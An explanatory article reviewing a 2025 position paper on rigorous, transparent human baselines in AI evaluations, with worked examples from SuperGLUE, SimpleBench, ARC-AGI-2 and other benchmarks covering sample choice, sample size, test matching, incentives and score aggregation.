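# The 2025 position paper on human baselines in AI evaluations: its case, its standards and how to apply them

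## What the paper argues and why human baselines matter

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. GSM8K, which Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use as their worked example in *Measuring what Matters*, consists of grade-school math word problems, and a system earns credit when its answer exactly matches the reference answer. The resulting percentage does not by itself show how good the system is, so researchers sometimes give the same test to people, called baseliners. The human baseline is a measurement of how these people perform, and it serves as a reference point for the system's score.

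A comparison between a model and humans is hard to interpret when it is reported without details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, notes that model reports, the public documents in which AI developers describe a model's tests and risks, may describe a model as scoring "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were. A reader of that phrase cannot tell whether the humans were virologists or undergraduates, how many there were, how long they had for each question, or whether they could use a search engine.

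The first thing missing is the reference population, the group of people the baseline is meant to represent. The right group depends on the question. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) want to know how close AI systems are to general human cognition, so they propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For tests of dangerous biological knowledge, McCaslin and colleagues expect experts to be the most informative comparison. The same model could easily outperform the first group and do much worse than the second. Even after the group is chosen, "human level" is ambiguous, because it could mean matching half of the people in the sample (the median) or nearly all of them (the 99th percentile).

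*Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. It is a position paper, which means it defends a view about how a field should work. It argues that human baselines for foundation models (large models that developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses) must become more rigorous and better documented before anyone can draw meaningful comparisons from them. Kevin Wei is the first author, and the other eight, listed alphabetically, are Michael Byun, Rachel Calcott, Evie Coxon, Chinmay Deshpande, Sunishchal Dev, Patricia Paskov, Anka Reuel and Xavier Roberts-Gaal. They first presented the work as *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* at an ICLR 2025 workshop on trust in language models. The full version appeared at ICML 2025, in volume 267 of the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research.

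According to its abstract, the paper argues that researchers, users of AI systems and policymakers all need human baselines to interpret test scores. People often claim "super-human" performance for models, but the existing baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support such claims. Measurement theory, which psychologists have long applied to tests of people, offers methods for producing better baselines. Later works that cite the paper give more detail on its findings.

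### Who needs the comparison

In machine learning, a problem conventionally counts as "solved" once the best system, working alone, surpasses a human baseline. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites the workshop version for this convention. If the baseline is wrong, researchers abandon a problem too early or keep working on one they have already solved.

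Most people outside the field have no feel for what 72 percent on a reasoning benchmark means, but they know roughly what other people can and cannot do. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason policymakers and the public need human comparisons to judge when AI can automate a task and to understand its risks.

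Safety decisions can also depend on the human baseline, and an error in the baseline can make a safety test too strict or too lenient. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample passages for developers to imitate. In one, undergraduate novices score 60 percent on a laboratory troubleshooting test, and an imaginary developer commits in advance to treating any lower score by the model as strong evidence that it lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill. Suppose the novices scored 60 only because they had no reason to try, and would have scored 70 with decent pay. A model at 65 would then trigger further testing although it does worse than a motivated novice. Now suppose the "novices" were mostly doctoral students and real novices score 50. A model at 55 would then pass as clearly harmless although it outperforms the people the developer is worried about.

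A developer could skip human baselines and compare each new model with the last one, though human performance is a steadier reference point. McCaslin and colleagues allow for comparisons between models in some cases but warn of a "ratcheting" effect. As the comparison models grow more capable, each new model looks like a small step, so capability can reach a worrying level without any single comparison revealing it.

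Kulveit and colleagues object to the comparison itself because they think benchmarks that pit a lone AI against a lone human push developers towards replacing workers. They would rather the field measured how well people and AI systems perform together. This is a serious objection to treating human performance as the finishing line, but a weaker one to the case for good baselines, because they keep standalone benchmarks for inexpensive screening and their central question also requires a baseline. To find out how much more a person can achieve with an AI, somebody has to measure what the person achieves without it.

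Romero and colleagues, who include Kevin Wei, see a different limitation. A baseline belongs to one test, and when systems saturate that test and researchers replace it with a harder one, the old baseline loses most of its use. They propose to estimate, for each test item, the share *p* of the world's population that would answer it correctly, and to place the item at level

$$L = -\log_B p,$$

where *B* is a base that they fit separately for each ability. With a base of 10, an item that one person in a hundred can solve sits at level 2, whichever test it came from. To get from the available samples to the whole world they ask a language model to extrapolate, using what is known about the age, schooling and language of each group. The idea is attractive, but the extrapolation has to start from real people's answers, so it inherits whatever is wrong with the samples underneath.

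### What the review of 115 baselines found

Wei and colleagues turned their recommendations into a checklist and used it to review 115 human baselines (113 in the workshop version). Romero and colleagues list the main faults the review documented: small samples, convenience samples, different test items for humans and models, and no reporting of uncertainty. A convenience sample consists of people chosen because they were easy to reach, such as the researchers' own graduate students.

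With only a handful of baseliners, the average depends heavily on who took part. A convenience sample can misrepresent the reference population no matter how large it is. If the humans answered only a subset of the questions, and that subset was easier or harder than the rest, the gap between the human and AI scores partly reflects the difference in questions. McCaslin and colleagues point out that without some measure of uncertainty for both scores, a reader cannot tell a real difference from random variation.

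This diagnosis has less independent support than the number of citations suggests. Wei also co-wrote the paper by Romero and colleagues. McCaslin and colleagues are a separate team, but they mostly cite the 2025 paper for these points and did not do their own count of the baselines.

Better corroboration comes from Bean and colleagues, who had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. Only 32.4 percent of the articles included a comparison with a human baseline, and only 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Neither figure directly measures the quality of human baselines, because most of the articles had none and the second figure covers comparisons of every kind. The coding was also somewhat noisy. On 46 articles that two reviewers read, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52, where 1 is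 perfect. Still, if about five out of six articles report no uncertainty, the field is unlikely to be careful about it for human scores.

### The SuperGLUE baselines

Two earlier papers had already found the same faults in well-known baselines, and both examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten English language-understanding tasks. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), Stanford University's yearly survey of the field, recorded that Microsoft's DeBERTa model had scored 90.3 on it, against 89.8 for the human baselines, but added that this did not mean AI had surpassed people on every task. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) tried to find out how the benchmark's creators and their sources had obtained the human figures. For some tasks, they could not find the number of participants, how the researchers had recited them, how much the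 participants differed from one another, or exactly what they had seen on the screen. The AI Index also cited a claim of superhuman performance in image classification that was based on a comparison with a single human annotator.

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined SuperGLUE task by task. The AI systems answered the full test sets, but the humans answered only 300 of 1,400 items on a word-meaning task and 100 items on each of six other tasks, which for one of them was 3 percent of the test. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one reading task to $23.75 on others, and for some tasks nobody had recorded it. The answer keys also had errors. One question asks what affects a moving object's change in motion, and the key marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as wrong. Understanding the question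 doesn't help a person choose between those answers, but a system trained on similar data may pick up the quirks of the people who wrote the key.

### From a weak baseline to a false claim

A bad human baseline leaves a claim of superhuman performance unsupported, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Declerck and colleagues make this distinction when discussing SuperGLUE. They find no real evidence that the language models of the time were superhuman, but add that without properly run comparisons nobody can claim the opposite either.

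The stronger conclusion doesn't follow, because the faults don't all favor the machine. Poor pay and thin instructions probably lowered the human scores. But on the six SuperGLUE tasks with 100 items, the benchmark's creators admitted only workers who had scored at or above the median in a training round, and then took the majority vote of five of them for each item. Both steps should push the human score above what a typical person would get alone. Cowley and colleagues point out that a badly designed comparison can understate an algorithm's performance as well as overstate it, for instance when people bring years of everyday experience to a task that the algorithm knows only from its training data. The direction of the error has to be worked out for each baseline, and for SuperGLUE the net direction is unclear.

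The size of the gap also matters. DeBERTa's lead was half a point, and almost any of the faults above could have produced or hidden it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, experts in the relevant fields average about 70 percent and leading models score 85 to 88, according to Romero and colleagues. A critic could fairly ask how those experts were chosen and how hard they tried, but would have to show a very large error in the human figure to turn a lead of at least fifteen points into a deficit. Pointing to a missing confidence interval would not be enough. The argument of Wei and colleagues is therefore strongest where the margin is small or the documentation is too poor to bound the error, and it gives no reason to think that today's models are weak.

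### Borrowing from the study of people

The constructive half of the paper starts from the observation that measuring what people can do is an old problem. Measurement theory covers how to turn something that can't be observed directly, such as reasoning ability, into numbers, and how to tell whether those numbers are trustworthy. One of its central ideas is construct validity, which Bean and colleagues define as the degree to which a test score provides evidence for claims about the thing the test is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits like personality, where there is no direct measurement to check a test against.

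Wei and colleagues reviewed the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation and used it to build a framework for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines. They turned the framework into a checklist that authors can fill in for their own work and readers can apply to someone else's. They then graded 115 existing baselines with it, which is somewhat circular because the same people wrote the standard and did the grading, and most of the researchers being graded had never seen it. The faults they found are still hard to dispute on those grounds, because researchers didn't need a checklist to know, for example, that humans and models should answer the same questions.

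An example makes it easier to judge whether such methods are worth the effort. Cowley and colleagues proposed three principles of their own (allow for the differences between human and machine cognition, match the test items, and follow good practice in psychology) and applied them in a study. The task was to recognize a new class of object after seeing one example. Because people have a lifetime of experience with real objects, the researchers used computer-generated nonsense shapes. Because people forget and computers do not, they showed blurred reminders of the earlier images during the test. They used pilot runs to help set pay at roughly $15 an hour and attention checks to help screen out careless answers. They reported accuracy with 95 percent confidence intervals, which are ranges computed by a method that captures the true value in 95 percent of repeated samples.

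| Items | Algorithm's accuracy, % | People's accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, class seen five times | 92.7 (90.5–95.1) | 94.6 (94.3–94.8) |
| Easy, class seen once | 54.4 (53.4–55.4) | 95.8 (95.3–96.3) |
| Hard, class seen five times | 79.6 (76.0–83.4) | 71.9 (71.4–72.4) |
| Hard, class seen once | 36.7 (35.7–37.7) | 70.4 (69.3–71.6) |

The algorithm beats people on hard items from familiar classes and roughly ties with them on easy ones. When it has seen a class only once, its performance drops sharply, while people's barely changes. A single average for each side would have hidden these differences and, depending on the mix of items, could have put either side ahead. The matched items and the intervals make the pattern believable.

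Even here the reference population is loosely defined. The analysis covered 134 adults who had signed up for small paid jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace. They may represent people in general well enough when the task is telling nonsense shapes apart, but they would not if it were troubleshooting a virology experiment.

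## Choosing whom to test and how many

Before researchers recruit anyone, they have to decide which people their claim concerns.

### Which humans

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose testing a representative sample of adults, which suits the very broad claim that a system matches human cognition across ten abilities, such as memory, reasoning and social understanding. They would sample widely to capture the full range of human ability. They would include only adults with an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school degree, because they also want the results to be relevant to real-world situations, which require knowledge that people usually acquire only by adulthood and through formal education.

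The education requirement sets a higher standard for AI to meet. Romero and colleagues instead use the whole world population as their reference, including babies and people with age-related cognitive decline. They acknowledge that AI may reach this "human level" more easily than the level of educated, healthy people. Either population can be a valid reference, but a company that wants to know whether a system can do office work learns little from a comparison that includes infants.

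How researchers report a result also affects the sample they need. Burnell and colleagues propose reporting the percentage of the sample that a system outperforms on each ability. A modest sample can estimate the median fairly well, but among 100 people the 99th percentile depends on the one or two best performers. Burnell and colleagues would examine even a 99th-percentile result further, because no practical sample is likely to capture everything people can do.

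Safety claims usually concern narrower groups. According to McCaslin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both regard a system that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher as high risk. Both also worry about a system that could help a malicious novice develop biological or chemical weapons. To test whether a system can do a junior AI researcher's work, a developer needs junior AI researchers to compare it with, and a representative sample of adults would contain almost none.

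McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state their expert baseliners' specific fields and their education or professional experience, because the word "expert" could cover expertise that has little to do with the threat. In one of their sample passages, an imaginary developer tests 15 people with doctorates in microbiology, synthetic biology, biochemistry or virology. They have 4 to 28 years of experience, and only seven have worked in a high-containment laboratory. The microbiologists average 71.2 percent on questions about modifying pathogens but 58.3 percent on questions about delivery mechanisms. A model that scored 65 percent on both sets would be below the microbiologists' average on the first and above it on the second. To get an expert baseline for the delivery questions, the developer would need to find people who work on delivery.

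### Recruiting without tilting the sample

Selection bias arises when the way people enter a sample is related to how well they would do on the test. One data set that Romero and colleagues use comes from ICAR, a set of public-domain reasoning tests, and covers nearly 97,000 people from 199 countries. Most were students, their average age was 26, and about three quarters lived in the United States. This sample represents humanity poorly, and recruiting another 97,000 people in the same way would not make it more representative.

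Bias in expert samples often comes from recruiting through professional networks. McCaslin and colleagues describe an imaginary developer that finds its 15 experts through an existing network, referrals from the first participants and messages to researchers who had recently published papers. Referrals tend to bring in colleagues with similar training. The developer discloses that 13 of the 15 work in the United States, and McCaslin and colleagues would also want it to disclose if all the experts came from one research group.

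*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a breakdown of the participants can reveal. It asked language models and scientists to predict the outcomes of 405 recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The scientists were right about 20 percent of the time and the models between 14 and 26 percent. With scores this close, whether the best models count as better than human depends largely on how good the experts were.

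Sehwag and colleagues recruited the baseliners separately from the experts who wrote the questions, so nobody answered a question they had helped create. Of the baseliners, 74.4 percent held doctorates, 17.9 percent master's degrees and 7.7 percent bachelor's degrees. Biologists made up 48.7 percent of the group, chemists 33.3 percent and physicists 17.9 percent. A third came from the United States and 17.9 percent from Argentina.

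These percentages are all consistent with a group of 39 people, seven of them physicists. The human scores are consistent with one answer to each of 405 tasks: 26 of 100 correct in physics, 47 of 203 in biology and 9 of 102 in chemistry. If these inferred numbers are right, seven physicists and a few people from neighboring fields answered about a hundred physics questions between them, and one careless participant could have moved the physics score by several points.

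Sehwag and colleagues also seem to have matched people to questions more loosely than they describe. They write that they assigned each expert to questions in their area of active research, but their list of experts' fields includes zoology under both high-energy physics and quantum physics, and "Digital Technologies Applied To Education" under catalysis. There may be a harmless explanation, such as some people registering under an old degree subject. If zoologists did answer questions about particle physics, the "expert" score is probably too low, which makes the models look better than they should. The effect isn't obvious in the results, though. The humans did best in physics, and their worst subject, chemistry, was also the hardest for the models on average.

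Participants' degrees and countries don't show how they came to take part, and the appendix on recruitment doesn't cover where Sehwag and colleagues looked for them or how many scientists declined. This matters because researchers with time to spare for a prediction test may differ from those busy running the experiments.

### Setting the number of people

Even an unbiased sample can differ from the population by chance. McCaslin and colleagues, citing Wei and colleagues, say researchers should ideally use a power calculation to choose the number of baseliners. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. The researcher decides the smallest difference that matters and the acceptable risk of missing it, then calculates how many baseliners the study needs.

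One example is SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning with many trick questions. Its human baseline is 83.7 percent, which its creators say comes from "our small sample of nine participants." They once compared this with 81.9 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable, then the top model, and concluded that people outperformed every model they had tested. By November 21, 2026, they had crossed out that conclusion, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in the subtitle. *SimpleBench* (2026), a page by the browser company Tabbit, lists the newer Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6 percent in September, though Tabbit could not recheck its figures at the source.

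According to Tabbit, each of the nine people answered 25 random questions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the baseline as "provisional" in *SimpleBench*. It says the full test has 213 questions, which each model answers five times.

To estimate how precise an average from nine people is, suppose that individual scores have a standard deviation (how far people typically fall from the average) of 10 points. This is reasonable because, even if all nine were equally good, the luck of which 25 questions they drew would produce a spread of about 7 points. The uncertainty in the average is then 10 divided by the square root of 9, or 3.3 points. Multiplying by 2.31, the factor for a sample this small, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 7.7 points on either side, from 76.0 to 91.4.

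Both Claude Fable's 81.9 and Claude Fable 5.1's 86.6 lie inside that interval, so nine people are too few to show that humans score higher than the older model or lower than the newer one. Nine were enough to show that humans outscored some earlier models. In a November 2025 version of the SimpleBench page, OpenAI's o1-preview stood at 41.7 percent, and sampling error could not plausibly explain a gap of 42 points. The best model then scored 76.4 percent, which is just inside the interval.

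The standard approximation for the number of people needed is

$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation between people and *δ* is the gap to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a test at the 5 percent level, meaning that the researcher accepts a 5 percent risk of announcing a gap when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power. The formula treats the model's score as fixed. The table applies it to three gaps under three assumptions about the spread.

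| Gap to detect | People needed, spread of 5 points | Spread of 10 points | Spread of 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8 | 32 | 71 |
| 2.9 points (Claude Fable 5.1 ahead) | 24 | 94 | 210 |
| 1.8 points (humans ahead of Claude Fable) | 61 | 243 | 546 |

Because researchers also have to estimate the spread from the sample, they need about two more people than each figure. With a spread of 10 points, detecting a gap of 5 points takes 30 to 35 people, and detecting a gap of 1.8 takes about 240. Halving the gap quadruples the number of people needed. With only nine people, the chance of detecting a true gap of 1.8 points is below one in ten, and the gap has to be about 11 points for the chance to reach 80 percent.

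The number of experts needed depends as much on the spread of their scores as on the gap to be detected, so a small pilot study is worth running before the researcher fixes the number. Experts' scores may vary more than the 10 points assumed here. McCaslin and colleagues' imaginary developer reports an average of 62 percent for its 15 experts, with a 95 percent interval from 51.7 to 72.3, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 19 points. At that spread, detecting a gap of 5 points would take about 110 experts in synthetic biology and related fields, and few developers could find that many at any price. Such a developer can still use a small expert sample if it states in advance the smallest gap the sample can detect and treats anything smaller as a tie.

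### A scale for the whole world population

A baseline of 240 people is a lot of work for a single test. Romero and colleagues propose common scales that are meant to serve every test. They define an item's level as $L = -\log_B p$, where *p* is the share of the world's population that would solve the item.

To estimate *p*, Romero and colleagues start from five collections of questions with known human success rates, among them ICAR and two international school assessments, PISA and TIMSS. A language model rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. A language model also receives the question, the correct answer, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate, and estimates what share of the world's population would answer correctly. In one PISA question, students use a formula that links a man's step length to his steps per minute to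 calculate his walking speed. Of the 15-year-olds in the sample, 19 percent solved it. The model has to adjust this figure for factors such as adults' forgotten algebra, limited schooling and aging. If it estimates 10 percent, the question is at level 1 on a base-10 scale.

Base 10 fit few of the abilities. The fitted bases run from about 1.3 for spatial reasoning to 32 for "volume", which reflects how long a task takes a competent person. Level 2 means that about one person in 1,000 succeeds on the volume scale, but 63 percent do on the spatial scale. To compare a system's levels across abilities, readers therefore have to convert them back into shares of people.

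To check the extrapolation, Romero and colleagues gave five language models the success rate of a subgroup, such as younger participants or a single country, and asked them to estimate the rate in the full sample, which the researchers already knew. This worked well on ICAR, where the models' average error was 3 to 4 points, compared with 6.8 points when the subgroup's rate was used as the estimate. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was between 0.92 and 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

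On TIMSS, which covers school mathematics and science in dozens of countries, the language models added almost nothing. Their errors averaged 12 to 16 points, against 12.9 for the unadjusted subgroup rates. The unadjusted rates were also a better guide to which questions were hard, with a correlation of 0.83, against 0.53 to 0.71 for the models.

The method also failed more in some groups of countries than in others. The correlation was about 0.59 for a group of mostly Western countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, South Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues take this as a sign that the method degrades predictably with cultural distance from the models' training data. Even if they are right, most of the world's people live outside the Western countries where the method works best, and a scale for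 the world population needs accurate results for them.

The last step, extrapolating from a full sample to the world, can't be checked directly because nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity. Disagreement among the language models gives some idea of the uncertainty. On a set of TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates for the world differed from the students' actual rates by 9 points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45. Some difference is reasonable, since the students were in school and most adults are not, but the models' estimates can't all be close to the truth.

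Errors also matter more on hard questions, because the scale is logarithmic. A question that 5 percent of people can solve is at level 1.3 with base 10. An estimate that is 4 percentage points too low, about the average error on ICAR, moves it to level 2. The same error on a question that half of all people can solve shifts the level by only 0.04. Claims of superhuman performance depend on the hard questions, where estimates are difficult to correct by testing real people, because a representative panel of 1,000 would contain, on average, one person able to solve a question at level 3.

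## Running the test and comparing the scores

Even a large, well-chosen sample of people gives a misleading baseline if they take a different test from the model. The questions, instructions, answer format, permitted tools and scoring rule should all match. If one doesn't, part of the gap between the two scores comes from the mismatch.

Writing each item only once helps keep the two tests aligned. *CogGym* (2026), a system for running psychology experiments on people and models, stores every trial in a single specification. Software turns it into a text prompt for models and a web page for people, with the same instructions, material and response options.

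The model's prompt and the web page people use should look different. An interface is fair when it lets both people and models show what they can do and gives neither extra information. ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, stores each grid as lists of digits, but people see the digits as colored squares and paint their answers with an editor that can copy regions and fill areas. If they had to read a 30-by-30 grid as 900 digits, many would fail puzzles they could otherwise solve.

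Mismatched test conditions can put either the people or the model at a disadvantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns of comparisons in which people get instructions, practice trials and attention checks while models get the question without preparation, which makes the model look weaker than it is. In other cases it's hard to tell who benefits. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compares an AI with contestants at the International Olympiad in Informatics under the official scoring. The contestants had five hours a day for three tasks, and the AI had one response per run. The study reports both sets of conditions, so readers can at least see that the AI and the contestants worked under different conditions, even if their scores were equal.

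### One virology test, two answer formats

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, has questions about how to fix problems in laboratory protocols. In the single-answer version, the test-taker picks the one correct option. In the multiple-response version, which SecureBio recommends, the test-taker gets credit only for picking all the correct statements and no others.

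The second format is much harder. With five options, someone guessing at random picks the single right answer one time in five but the right set only one time in 32. Even someone with a 73 percent chance of judging each statement correctly, independent of the others, gets all five right only about 21 percent of the time.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti show in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) that the choice of format can hide progress. In its report on o3, OpenAI used the single-answer version, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 percent. When SecureBio later ran the multiple-response version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier single-answer version may have been saturated. OpenAI had also used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, so the format may not account for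 the whole difference.

The human scores come from the multiple-response version, on which o3 scored 44 percent. Comparing them with o3's 59 percent on the single-answer version overstates its lead over the experts by 15 points. Reed and colleagues make the same kind of comparison for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, setting its single-answer score beside the experts' multiple-response score, and they flag the mismatch in a note. The mismatch favors the model, but nobody can correct for it without testing experts on the easier single-answer version.

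The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) avoids this problem. It uses the multiple-response format and leaves out the 172 of 279 questions that require images. It compares the model with the experts' score of 21.1 percent on the remaining text-only questions and limits its conclusions to that subset.

### Time, pay and effort

Even when people get the same questions as the model, they need enough time and a reason to try. Elicitation is the effort researchers make to draw out the best performance from a person or a model. If researchers elicit people poorly, the human baseline is too low and the model looks too strong.

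*AwarenessBench* (2026), for example, gives its human participants a questionnaire that takes three to five hours. They may rest and choose when to work, but the form doesn't save their progress automatically. Unlike a model, some people will be tired or in a hurry when they answer the last questions.

Pay matters for the same reason. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026) reviews how researchers pay participants in studies of decisions made with AI. It distinguishes pay for completion, pay for performance and bonuses that depend on luck. Participants paid only for completion have no financial reason to think hard about difficult questions.

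Payment is one condition that researchers need not match. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested whether promising money in the prompt improves language models' accuracy and found no real difference. Its explanation, that a model always exerts its maximum effort, is too strong for models with adjustable reasoning. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models use computing time when they design machine-learning experiments, on a scale where the best human experts score 1. Anthropic's Opus 5.0 scored 0.58 on its low reasoning setting, 0.97 on medium and 1.29 on maximum. Depending on the setting, a headline could present the same model as worse than the experts, equal to them or better, although only the low setting's 95 percent interval excludes a tie. Settings and budget affect a model's performance somewhat as pay and time affect people's, and a poor choice for either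 the model or the people distorts the comparison.

### What 100 percent meant on ARC-AGI-2

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, designed it to be easy for people and hard for AI. Its leaderboard listed a "human panel" at 100 percent.

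That figure meant that at least two people had solved each puzzle within two attempts. It was not any individual's score. ARC Prize removed the puzzles that fewer than two people had solved, so the figure could hardly have been lower. The requirement was also looser than it sounds, because about a third of the candidate puzzles had more than one test grid. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), a puzzle passed if two people each solved at least one of its test grids.

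Suppose nine people try a puzzle and each has an even chance of solving it. There are 2⁹ = 512 equally likely patterns of success and failure. In one of them nobody succeeds, and in nine of them exactly one person does. The chance that at least two succeed is therefore

$$1 - \frac{1 + 9}{512} = \frac{502}{512} \approx 98\%.$$

A panel of people who each solve half the puzzles thus appears to solve nearly all of them. A model with a 50 percent success rate would also reach 98 percent if it had nine independent runs on each puzzle and needed only two successes. Even a puzzle that one person in nine can solve would pass the two-solver test 26 percent of the time.

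A forum analysis, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, tried to work out the average person's score. Its author read from a chart that about 4.8 people had solved each puzzle in the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses for the leaderboard. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* says about 9 to 10 people attempted each puzzle. Dividing 4.8 by the number of attempts gives an estimate of 48 to 53 percent.

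ARC Prize's own averages are higher. In its launch post, ARC Prize (2025) listed 60 percent for the average person in the same table as the 100 percent. ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the page that hosts the puzzles, gives an average of 66 percent for the public evaluation set.

| Human figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved, at least in part |
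| 75% | Success on the final puzzles, aggregated by puzzle |
| 66% | Share of attempts that succeeded; also the average on the public evaluation set |
| 62% | Share of attempts that succeeded, including those on discarded puzzles |
| 60% | Average person, in the launch post |
| 53% or lower | Average person on the semi-private set, in the forum analysis |

The forum estimate is probably too low. Chollet and colleagues recorded 13,405 attempts on 1,848 test grids, or about 7.3 attempts per grid. If that was also typical of the semi-private set, 4.8 solvers would mean a success rate of 66 percent. ARC Prize gives the same figure for the public evaluation set, which it matched in difficulty to the semi-private set. This agreement doesn't prove that the forum estimate is too low, because the 7.3 includes attempts on puzzles that ARC Prize later discarded. All these averages for the final puzzles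 also slightly overstate human performance, since ARC Prize selected the puzzles using the same attempts and kept some hard ones only because two testers happened to solve them.

Whether AI had passed people depended on which of these figures it was compared with. The forum author counted OpenAI's GPT-5.2, at 52.9 percent, as ahead of the average human, but it was 13 points behind the 66 percent figure. Google's Gemini Deep Think later reached 85 percent, above every average in the table, but a reader who compared it with the 100 percent figure would have concluded that people were still ahead.

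### Ninety minutes and five dollars a puzzle

The human scores also depend on how ARC Prize ran the sessions. Participants came to a conference room for 90 minutes and received $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. The pay was generous and directly rewarded success, but the forum author points out that paying per solution in a fixed time also rewards people for skipping hard puzzles.

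A rough calculation supports this. The typical attempt took 2.3 minutes and 62 percent of attempts succeeded, so a participant could earn about $13 in ten minutes of ordinary puzzles. Spending ten more minutes on a hard puzzle with an even chance of success would earn $2.50 on average. A participant who wanted the money would have moved on to another puzzle, and their score would understate what they could do with patience.

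It is unclear how many did so. Chollet and colleagues observed that most participants worked through the puzzles in order, as instructed, and that faster participants tended to be more accurate. But the median time for successful attempts was 2.2 minutes, only slightly below the median for all attempts, so people don't seem to have spent much longer on the puzzles they failed.

Earlier tests of people on the first version of ARC used a different design. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2025) collected attempts from more than 1,700 people. According to the forum analysis, participants earned $10 for attempting five puzzles, plus $1 if they had solved one picked at random. Because the number of puzzles was fixed, they gained nothing by skipping a hard one, but the possible extra dollar gave them little reason to struggle with it. A better design would combine a fixed set of puzzles and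 ample time with the $5 reward.

### Average, best or fastest

How researchers summarize the scores can reverse the result. For *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to build AI agents for seven business tasks. Two people attempted each task. The table shows their scores, out of 1, beside the average score of three builds by an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

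| Task | Weaker person | Stronger person | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice checks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Customer-call records | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Slides | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline service | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Customer-data questions | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Banking service | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The AI agent loses to the stronger person on six of the seven tasks. Against the average of the two people, it loses four and wins three. Against the weaker person, it wins four, loses two and ties one. Srivastava and colleagues report both attempts, so readers can check these counts. They averaged only the agent's successful builds, which makes the agent look better than it was.

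Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, at least two per task, and compared the models' average performance with the best human run. This sets a demanding standard, which makes a model's win more impressive. But the best human score depends on how many people try. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of three people scores on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of six scores 1.27 above it. A developer could make the standard harder or easier to beat by changing the number of experts, so a claim that a model beat the best expert means little without that number.

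Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, used the fastest people instead. Project Euler is a website of mathematical programming problems that records how long after publication each user first solved a problem. Many users start late, so the researchers kept only the five fastest times for each problem and took their geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of the five). This reduces the error from late starts but selects the fastest of a large number of solvers. Holmes and Schmitt acknowledge that the result is probably shorter than the average time a broader group of strong solvers would need. In April 2026 the strongest models could solve problems that took the fastest people roughly 2.5 to 4.3 hours, half of the time. The models would probably look more capable if the baseline were the broader group's average time, because the same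 problems would count as longer.

ARC Prize changed its human baseline for ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions in which the number of moves counts. It first compared AI with the second-best human player on each level, but on at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make it impossible to match that player, however well someone played afterward. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize therefore switched to the median player. ARC Prize still describes the games as "100% solvable by humans" because at least two people beat each one. On the 25 public games, people won 145 of 342 plays, or 42 percent.

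The median human score suits a claim about typical people, and the best attempt suits a claim about the top of a profession if enough of its members took part.

### Whether baseliners may use AI

Whether a human baseline should allow the use of AI depends on the question the evaluation is meant to answer. Many people now work with AI every day, so a baseline without it may describe a way of working that is disappearing, but a baseline with it no longer measures human ability alone.

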